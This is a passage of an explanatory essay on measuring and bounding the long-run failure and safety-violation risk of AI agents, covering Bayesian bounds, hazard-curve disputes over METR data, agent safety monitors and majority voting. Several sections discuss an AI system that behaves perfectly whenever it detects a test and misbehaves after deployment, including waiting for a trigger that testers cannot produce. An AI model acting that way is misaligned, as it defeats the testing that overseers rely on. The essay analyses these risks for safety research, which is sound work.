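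[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The worst q is small enough to have probably escaped notice so far and large enough to matter later. Minimising the formula over q gives these figures for a long clean record:

| Future steps, compared with clean steps so far | Worst-case survival if P = 50% | Worst-case survival if P = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| As many | 82.8% | 97.4% |
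| Ten times as many | 59.6% | 92.7% |
| A hundred times as many | 51.6% | 90.5% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 90% |

A clean record is reassuring about a future of similar length. It adds nothing for an unlimited future, where the worst-case probability of no failure falls back to the assessor's initial probability that the system is perfect.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini use the same reasoning to plan the release of self-driving cars. A small fleet's clean record supports a limited period of further driving. If that period is also clean, it supports a longer one. A growing fleet uses up its permitted mileage sooner, so they convert the mileage limit into calendar time. Software updates complicate the calculation because part of the record comes from an older version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent methods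 that carry over some of the earlier evidence.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor also state how likely the risk is to lie in various ranges. Failure-free operation can then make the higher ranges less likely and raise the worst-case chance of surviving forever, although it can never rule out risks very close to zero. Their conservative priors can require much more testing than a uniform prior. For 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will be failure-free, one of them requires 46,861 failure-free uses, compared with 4,602 for a uniform prior.

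A single failure shows that the system is not perfect, so the worst-case chance of surviving forever drops to zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after engineers fix a fault, it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again. They also note that even small departures from independence between steps can significantly affect the results.

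### What could justify a belief in perfection

Zhao and colleagues suggest two kinds of evidence that a product is perfect: a design so simple that its makers had a realistic chance of getting it right, and the record of similar products made by the same process. If nine earlier products had all been perfect, a uniform prior on the process's success rate would give the tenth a 10/11 chance (about 91%) of being perfect too. But observers can know only that the nine ran for a long time without failing, not that they were perfect, and the new product may differ from them in some way that matters.

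Mathematical proof can add support, but Littlewood and Strigini describe its limits. A proof may contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

A large AI model is a poor candidate for perfection because it is complex and because, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini note, machine learning undermines the established methods of verifying software. A small component around the model, such as a check that blocks a defined class of actions, is a better candidate. Strigini and Povyakalo count only faults that would violate a safety requirement, so the check could be perfect in their sense even if it sometimes blocked harmless actions.

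A change in inputs can invalidate both a measured failure rate and a claim of perfection, but the claim of perfection survives more kinds of change. If a system fails only on one rare kind of input, and that kind becomes a thousand times more common, the risk rises a thousandfold. A perfect system doesn't fail on any familiar input, so a change in how often each kind occurs doesn't affect its risk. It can still fail on new kinds of input, because Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) define perfection as holding only "in a specific operating environment".

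The risk is harder to estimate if the system might behave differently under test. Suppose we initially give a 50% chance that the system is perfect, a 45% chance that it is ordinarily fallible, and a 5% chance that it behaves perfectly in tests but not in service. Clean tests gradually rule out ordinary fallibility, but they don't change the odds between the other two possibilities, because both pass every test. The probability that the system is perfect therefore can never exceed 50/55, or about 91%.

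### Learning from near misses

Near misses provide information about risk that a count of failures leaves out. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss, with heads for nuclear war. Sixty-six tails in a row are not enough to pin down a small chance of heads, since by the rule of three the yearly risk could still be as high as 4.5%. But the coin nearly came up heads in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and President Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. Using such evidence, Hellman estimates the risk at around 1% a year.

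The method breaks an accident into a chain of events and estimates the probability of each link, given that the earlier ones have happened. The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a fragment ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Hellman argues that analysts could have estimated the last two links, the fire and the crash, from fires on other aircraft, and that the result might well have led to the fleet being grounded.

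If an accident requires three events in sequence, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance once the earlier ones have happened, its risk is one in a billion. Testers could estimate that risk with tens of thousands of trials of each event, whereas testing the whole sequence would take billions. To do this, they must be able to start trials partway through the sequence. If they have to wait for the first two events to happen naturally, they can test the third only once in a million steps.

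The estimate covers only the chains of events that someone has thought of, and the probabilities of the later events often rest on thin evidence. Hellman puts the chance that a Soviet submarine would have fired its nuclear torpedo in 1962 at around 25%, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to. These probabilities can also change as conditions change. Kennedy had a week to think because newspapers agreed to keep the crisis secret, and Hellman doubts that today's media would do the same.

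For self-driving cars, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini say that a major concern is how near misses relate to actual accidents. For an AI system that behaved well whenever it detected a test, there could be no such relation. Its tests would produce few near misses, and its first serious attempt at harm might come after deployment and succeed.

### Extrapolating from the worst outputs

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer today may get a dangerous one tomorrow. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given bad behaviour its "elicitation probability". A few queries may have a much higher probability than the rest, and a larger set is more likely to include one of them. The paper finds that the highest elicitation probability in a set grows predictably with the number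 of queries, so a developer can measure the trend on a small set and extend it to the number expected after deployment.

Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. At that ratio, a million test queries could support a forecast for a billion. This covers far more queries than counting failures can, but like Butler and Finelli's extrapolation, it relies on the trend continuing.

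The forecast becomes less reliable the more real queries differ from the test queries. Users may make new kinds of requests, and attackers deliberately search for the worst queries. If the model misbehaves only when it detects signs of real use, and no test query contains those signs, the measured trend will not reflect that danger at all.

### Estimating risk without finding a failure

Researchers can also estimate the risk from a model's internal workings, without finding an input that makes it fail. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a simplified example in which a model acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling.

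That estimate holds only if the 20 features are independent. If they always switched on together, the probability would be one in a hundred. The centre's method tracks the likely pattern of activity through the network layer by layer, and it can lose this kind of connection. In one of the centre's examples, a network computes the same yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the two results agree. They always do, but the method treats them as separate coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. The centre regards this as a fundamental flaw of working layer by layer.

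*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate these probabilities, using small language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, samples them more often, and corrects for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores that the model gives its possible outputs, and extends it to rare ones. Both did better than plain random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

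These estimates also apply only to a chosen distribution of inputs. The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the distribution by adding noise, or by including everything a team of attackers might produce. The dangerous inputs that arise in practice may still have low probability under the wider distribution.

The centre mainly hopes to catch a system that pretends to be harmless during testing. Such a system would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of acting catastrophically in a test would be tiny but still much higher than a harmless system's. A rough estimate of this probability could be enough to tell the two apart, if the software that flags catastrophic actions has some chance of recognising them.

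That would not work if the system were waiting for a signal that testers could not produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expected somebody to solve later. The centre proposes that the estimate should draw on everything the system itself knows about its future inputs, but this is still a research goal.

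## Whether an AI agent's risk falls, holds or rises as it runs

Most measurements of AI agents on long tasks count failures to finish the job, which is not the same as entering an unacceptable state. An agent may give up halfway without doing harm, or finish the job and do permanent damage on the way. Task-failure data are still useful because they are the largest record of how an agent's reliability changes as the work gets longer, but researchers disagree about what they show. A few smaller experiments count broken safety rules directly.

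### Time horizons and the constant-risk model

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, measures each model's performance by its time horizon. It gives agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rates to find the horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures human working time, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can act alone for two hours. In this dispute, then, a step is a minute of human working time.

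Time horizons have grown from about an hour for the best model in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This growth is measured across successive models, so it does not show whether any one model's risk changes as it runs.

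Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work. Each agent then has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. This pattern would arise if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any of them meant failing the whole task. Under Ord's model, an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's figure for this ratio was about 0.25 for the best AI model of the time, which Ord thought was within the margin of error.

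On this model, doubling the horizon halves the risk per minute. If the horizon kept doubling forever and an operator always switched to the newest model, the risks of a fixed daily workload would add up to a finite total. But with a starting horizon of 27 hours and eight hours of human work a day, that total would be about 32, and the chance of never failing a task would be roughly one in a hundred trillion.

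In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-risk hypothesis. The month before, Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard generalisation of the constant-risk model:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t. The scale λ sets how long the agent lasts, and the shape k sets how its risk changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if k is one, falls if k is below one, and rises if k is above one, as in a machine that wears out. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6, and his estimate for people was about 0.37. Ord pointed out that an extra parameter always improves the fit, so a better fit alone would not have shown that the risk changes. He changed his mind because k was significantly below one for every model.

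### A risk that falls too slowly

Even if the risk does fall this way, an agent that runs forever is certain to fail eventually. With a shape of 0.6, the risk per minute is proportional to 1/t^0.4, which tends to zero more slowly than 1/t, so by the summability theorem the total risk is infinite.

If a task is x times as long as the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success is 0.5 raised to the power x^k, where k is the shape. For a task ten times as long as the horizon, with a shape of 0.6, x^k is about 4 and the chance of success is about 6%.

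| Task length, in multiples of the 50% horizon | Risk per minute, compared with the risk at the horizon (shape 0.6) | Success, constant risk | Success, shape 0.6 | Success, shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 20% |
| 100 | 16% | practically zero | 0.002% | 2.2% |

The same is true of every Weibull curve, because the risk falls as 1/t^(1−k) and k is always above zero. METR's own curve is log-logistic instead, and its risk on very long tasks falls in proportion to 1/t, which is still not fast enough. All the curves in the dispute therefore imply certain failure on a long enough task, although this extrapolates far beyond the tasks METR tested.

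The choice of curve also greatly affects estimates for short tasks. If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant risk implies that it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of nearly nine minutes. With a shape of 0.6, that falls to about half a minute. Ord notes that Hamilton's Weibull curves and METR's log-logistic curves fit the data about equally well, yet the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. METR does not report a 99% horizon. It says an accurate figure would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result.

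A risk that falls within each task also does little to help an agent that keeps starting new tasks, because each one begins with the high early risk. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because each problem is a fresh start. With a shape of 0.6, an agent has a 6% chance of completing one task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, but only a 0.1% chance of completing ten independent tasks that are each as long as the horizon.

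### How easy and hard tasks imitate a falling risk

Hamilton's result could also arise without the risk falling within any task. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5%. The agent fails nearly all the long, hard tasks, so its successes on long tasks are mostly on easy ones. A single curve fitted to all the results would show the risk falling to 3.5% per minute after ten minutes and 1.03% after an hour. The predicted risk for Downey's tumour patients fell for the same reason.

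Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's data contain such a mixture. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on each of these tasks, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

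The same ambiguity affects OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own research work. In October, agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the risk were constant and the tasks equally difficult, doubling the length would have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%. But success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A mixture of easy and hard work could explain why the rate fell so little.

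In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that even an accurate Weibull or log-logistic curve fitted across tasks cannot show that the risk falls within them. (This is a different Zhao from the one who worked on the probability of perfection.) In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies the risk throughout the task. If the curve over all tasks has a Weibull shape of 0.6, the risk within each task could have any shape from 0.6 upwards, because for each of these shapes some spread of difficulty produces exactly the same curve. In one simulation, every task had a constant risk but difficulty varied widely, and a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

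Mixing can make a constant or rising risk look like a falling one, but in this model it cannot do the reverse. A curve that shows a rising risk is therefore evidence that the risk rises, as long as difficulty varies in the same way at every length.

### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once can help to tell a falling risk from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In Zhao's model, the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−Zt^k), where Z depends on the task's difficulty. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, e^(−2Zt^k), which equals the chance of succeeding once on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds at every level of difficulty, so it also holds for the average over all tasks, and the analyst does not need to know how difficulty varies.

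If an agent's risk is constant, it should be as likely to complete two one-hour tasks as one two-hour task. If the risk falls during each task with a shape parameter of 0.5, the equivalent single task is four hours long. If the risk rises with a shape parameter of 2, the equivalent task is about one hour and 25 minutes long.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no statistically significant evidence of a falling risk in any of the main analyses. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising risk. GPT-5, for example, succeeded twice on tasks of a given length about as often as it succeeded once on tasks 1.2 times as long. The newer data are less clear. Nine of the ten leading models showed a significant rise over all tasks, but none did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times METR had estimated rather than measured.

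These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. If, for example, a fault in the testing software made runs of the same task succeed or fail together, the risk would seem to rise even if it did not. Zhao reduced this danger by comparing runs from different batches. The test also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. If it is not, the apparent rise may only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. To find out, researchers would have to stop the same task at several lengths, but METR's data include each task at only one length.

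### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, varied the length of a task simple enough for them to score every step. They gave language models a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

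To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, the largest models were nearly perfect, but the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone had some effect on them. Adding wrong answers made even the largest models less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict how a text continues will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

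Models that reasoned before answering avoided this problem. In reasoning mode, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate after a record of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Removing the earlier turns from the record helped the other models, while telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. These models date from 2025. Adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, but Sinha and colleagues report the same effect on more realistic tests.

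If an agent's first mistake is fatal, this effect cannot raise the hazard, because the hazard at each step is the risk of failure given that the agent has not already failed. The effect can raise the hazard if the agent makes smaller errors that it survives, such as saving a wrong note to its memory. As an invented example, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a small error at each step, and the first such error permanently raises its risk of a fatal one from one in 10,000 per step to one in 1,000. After 100 steps, about 62% of the surviving agents would have made a small error, and the survivors' average risk would be more than six times the starting risk. That average would keep rising until it leveled off near one in 1,000.

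### A model in which a violation is certain

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied safety violations, mainly leaks of sensitive data. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated workplace, counting each use of a tool as one step. After each step, they rated the agent's situation as safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The rating depended on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and whether anyone could undo what it had done. They used 285 runs, with 2,375 transitions between steps, to estimate the probability of moving between these levels.

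Dhodapkar and Pishori's model implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation, but this follows from how they built it. An agent cannot unread a file, so in the model it never returns to a lower level. Every level has a route to "violated", the only level an agent can never leave, so with fixed probabilities an agent that keeps running must end up there. The model has no level for an agent that has finished its task and stopped, which real agents did after about eight steps on average. Dhodapkar and Pishori say that the result applies only to agents that run indefinitely without supervision.

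We can calculate the risk of a violation at each step from their probabilities. For an agent that starts at the safe level, the risk is zero on the first step, about 5% on the second and 9% on the fifth, and then settles at about 7%. A model with a few levels and fixed probabilities always settles at a constant risk, so it cannot represent a risk that keeps falling toward zero without reaching it.

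The average also combines types of task with very different violation rates. All 100 runs of communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 runs that involved handling data, but only 2 of 67 debugging runs and 4 of 90 system administration runs did. Because the mild level is more common in communication tasks, it looks more dangerous than the critical level in the combined data. The chance of a violation within five steps is 46% for the mild level and 30% for the critical level.

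Some of the violations may not have been real. The rating method had no access to the contents of emails, so it could count an email as a leak even if the agent had removed all the sensitive data first.

The model works better for short-range warnings. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that uses separate probabilities for each type of task and tested it on 72 further runs. It flagged 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and raised false alarms in 4 of the other 34.

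### Forgetting a rule in a long conversation

A long conversation can make an agent more likely to break a safety rule even if nothing has gone wrong so far. Shen and colleagues tested this in 103 scenarios, in which a user sets a task along with a safety rule, such as backing up a file before deleting it. Later the user asks the agent to resume the task, with or without repeating the rule. In half the versions, between 56 and 160 messages of harmless conversation on other subjects come before this request. Each scenario has four versions, for a total of 412, and each model ran every version five times. The table shows the share of runs in which GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule.

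| | User repeats the rule | User does not repeat the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long conversation | 1.0% | 12.4% |

A stricter measure counts a failure only if the model completed the matching run safely when the user repeated the rule. On that measure, the rate for GPT-5.5 was 11.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4% to 17.1%. The other models ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. The long conversations contained only about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the original rule was still in the text the model received.

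The experiment compares only two lengths, so it cannot show whether the risk keeps rising. If the risk stayed at 12.4% and the tasks were independent, an agent that resumed 20 such tasks would have a 93% chance of breaking at least one rule. If long conversations always kept the risk above some fixed level, a violation would eventually be certain. Shen and colleagues note that this need not happen if someone resets the conversation or repeats the rules.

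The proposed defence, STAR-Guard, has two layers. In one, a language model reads each user message as it arrives and stores any lasting safety rule outside the conversation. When the user resumes a task, the model picks out the rules that apply and repeats them to the agent. The other layer is an ordinary program that checks every action the agent proposes against those rules before the action takes place. It blocks forbidden actions, and if a required step such as a backup is missing, it can carry out that step and then check again.

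Shen and colleagues tested the layers separately on Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that broke the rule in 31.1% of long conversations when the user did not repeat it. Repeating the stored rules cut this to 4.3%, checking actions to 2.1%, and both together to 1.9%. Combining them may have added little because both layers use the same stored rules. If the language model fails to store a rule, or to recognise that it applies, neither layer can enforce it.

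With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put its risk below about 0.6% per resumed task, with 95% confidence. But each of 103 scenarios was run five times, and repeats of a scenario may well have the same result. Counting each scenario once raises the limit to 2.9%. At a 0.6% risk, an agent would have an even chance of breaking a rule within about 120 resumed tasks, and at 2.9%, within about 24.

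The scenarios also cover only rules that require a step before a sensitive action, so the test does not show how well STAR-Guard enforces rules that forbid an action. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still broke a rule in 0.2% of its runs with STAR-Guard, or about one run in 515. Its difference of one run from GPT-5.5 is too small to show that GPT-5.5 was safer.

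## Lowering the risk with redundancy

Engineers can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts by giving several parts the same job and comparing their results. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) studied circuits in which every component sometimes gives a wrong output. According to *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018), he showed that enough redundancy can drive the circuit's probability of error toward zero.

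The simplest scheme is to run three copies of the system and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. In this section, a step is one decision made by vote, and a failure is a wrong decision.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025 a system called MAKER used voting to get a language model through more than a million steps without a mistake. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to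 zero with more disks.

MAKER first splits the task into the smallest possible pieces, so that each call to the model covers a single move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. Each call omits the rest of the history, so old mistakes and irrelevant text cannot confuse the model.

Splitting the task also makes voting practical. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time gets 500 moves in a row right about 0.7% of the time. If each vote covered 500 moves, the system would need about 150 attempts on average to get one correct sequence.

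For each move, MAKER keeps asking the model until one answer leads every other by k votes. Meyerson and colleagues set k at 3, so MAKER accepts an answer if the first three match, but keeps asking after a two-to-one split.

Before counting votes, MAKER also discards any answer that breaks the required format or runs past 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate. But the filter reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the moves where voting is most likely to choose a wrong answer.

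With these three measures, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even for 2025, made every move correctly. By the rule of three, one error-free run of this length shows with 95% confidence only that the risk per step is below about one in 350,000, and the argument that it is much lower relies on a formula.

### The error formula

Suppose each vote is independently right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree. The second assumption is the worst case, because wrong votes split among many answers are easier to outvote.

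Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Since every winning sequence has a mirror image, the right answer's overall odds of winning are also (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. This gives

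chance of a wrong decision = 1 ÷ [1 + (p/(1 − p))^k]

If each vote is right 99% of the time, p/(1 − p) is 99, so each extra vote of lead cuts the risk about 99-fold.

| Required lead k | Risk per step | Average errors in a million steps | Chance of any error in a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically 100% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 102 | practically 100% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.03 | 64% |
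| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), or 3.1 votes for a lead of three and 4.1 for a lead of four. An error is probable with a lead of three, but raising the lead to four reduces the chance to 1% and takes only a third more computing.

### Letting the lead grow with age

With a fixed lead, the risk at each step stays constant, so a system that never stops will eventually make a wrong decision. Meyerson and colleagues show that, for a task of known length, the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A system with no end date can apply the same idea by raising the lead as it ages, fast enough that its risks add up to a finite total. It then has a nonzero chance of never failing.

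Suppose that votes are right 99% of the time and the required lead is one more than the number of digits in the step's number. The lead is 2 for steps 1 to 9, 3 for steps 10 to 99, and 8 at the millionth step. Each block of steps with the same lead is ten times as long as the previous one, but its risk per step is about 99 times lower, so its total risk is about a tenth as large. The risks over all future steps add up to about 0.1%, so the system has about a 99.9% chance of never making a wrong decision. Even at its trillionth step, it needs only about 14 votes.

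The lead could grow more slowly than this, but there is a limit. If it rose by one each time the system's age grew 99-fold, every block would carry about the same total risk, and the sum would be infinite. Raising it by one for every 50-fold increase in age would keep the sum finite. In general, the lead at step t has to grow at least as fast as c × ln t ÷ ln(p/(1 − p)), where c can be any constant greater than one.

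### The floor set by a common cause

All of this depends on the votes being independent. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) notes that if agents err independently and do better than chance, the probability that a majority vote is wrong falls exponentially with the number of agents. The paper's own theory of more complex networks leaves out correlated failures and confident mistakes.

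Suppose each step has a one-in-a-billion chance of an event that makes every vote wrong in the same way, such as a corrupted task description, a bug in the program that counts the votes, or a situation that the model always misreads. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It adds one in a billion to the risk per step, and adding more votes can't remove that risk.

| Required lead k | Risk per billion steps, independent votes | Risk per billion steps, with the common cause |
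|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 1.105 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| 100 | practically zero | 1.000 |

The figures are average failures per billion steps. The chance of failure from this common cause is only 0.1% over a million steps, but it rises to 63% over a billion. Over an unlimited life, failure is certain, even if the lead keeps growing. A system can have a chance of never failing only if the common-cause risks themselves have a finite sum.

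Voting can still reduce risk when voters share a problem. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters that sometimes enter a shared-failure state, in which their error rate changes but they still err independently. Extra votes reduce the risk if each vote in that state is still right more than half the time. If each is wrong more than half the time, extra votes make a wrong decision in that state more likely, and the overall risk approaches the probability of entering the state as votes are added.

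### Why the puzzle is a favourable case

MAKER came closest to an error at step 10,241, which took 18 votes to decide. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of its peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. If every vote had been right 99% of the time, a step needing this many votes would have been very unlikely even in a million steps. The model evidently had particular trouble with this position, though it isn't obvious why.

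Such steps can make voting fail. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two blocks of pieces by sliding and jumping. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 96% of runs with 16 pieces in each block but in none with 15, although that version takes only 255 moves. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but with 15 pieces it got some moves wrong more than half the time. If each vote has only a 40% chance of being right, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is three votes, and less than 2% when it is ten.

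Pushkin and Abbé found no such steps in the Towers of Hanoi. They tested o4-mini on puzzles with up to 12 disks, and its error rate was at most 8% at every step.

The puzzle also has one right move at each step, so correct votes always match. The researchers knew the right answers in advance and could measure the model's error rate before choosing k. An agent that answers email has neither advantage. Several replies may be acceptable, which splits the vote, and nobody may know until much later which reply did harm. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. But if one model made all those judgements, its mistakes would be another common cause of error.

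### Programs that fail together

Long before language models, software engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, several such programs perform the same calculation and the majority result is used. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether the failures are independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

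Twenty-three of the versions were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

The students had not copied from one another, and shared failures often involved programs from both universities. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

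*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the programs they wrote, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many contained the same geometrical mistake. They computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

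Voting still helped a good deal. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. But the groups that failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs, close to the worst case. Voting had removed almost all the errors peculiar to one program and left the shared ones, much like the floor in the earlier calculation.

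### Shared mistakes among language models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code from twelve models on 224 programming problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the expected gain.

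Models that judge other models' work also share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth about 2.18 independent votes. The effective number of votes is n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, here 0.39. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

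A majority vote can be less accurate than its best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which is close to the worst case that MAKER's formula assumes.

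It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. These results may not conflict, because the first is about models choosing the same wrong answer and the second is about programs failing the same tests.

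### Cheating that spreads between agents

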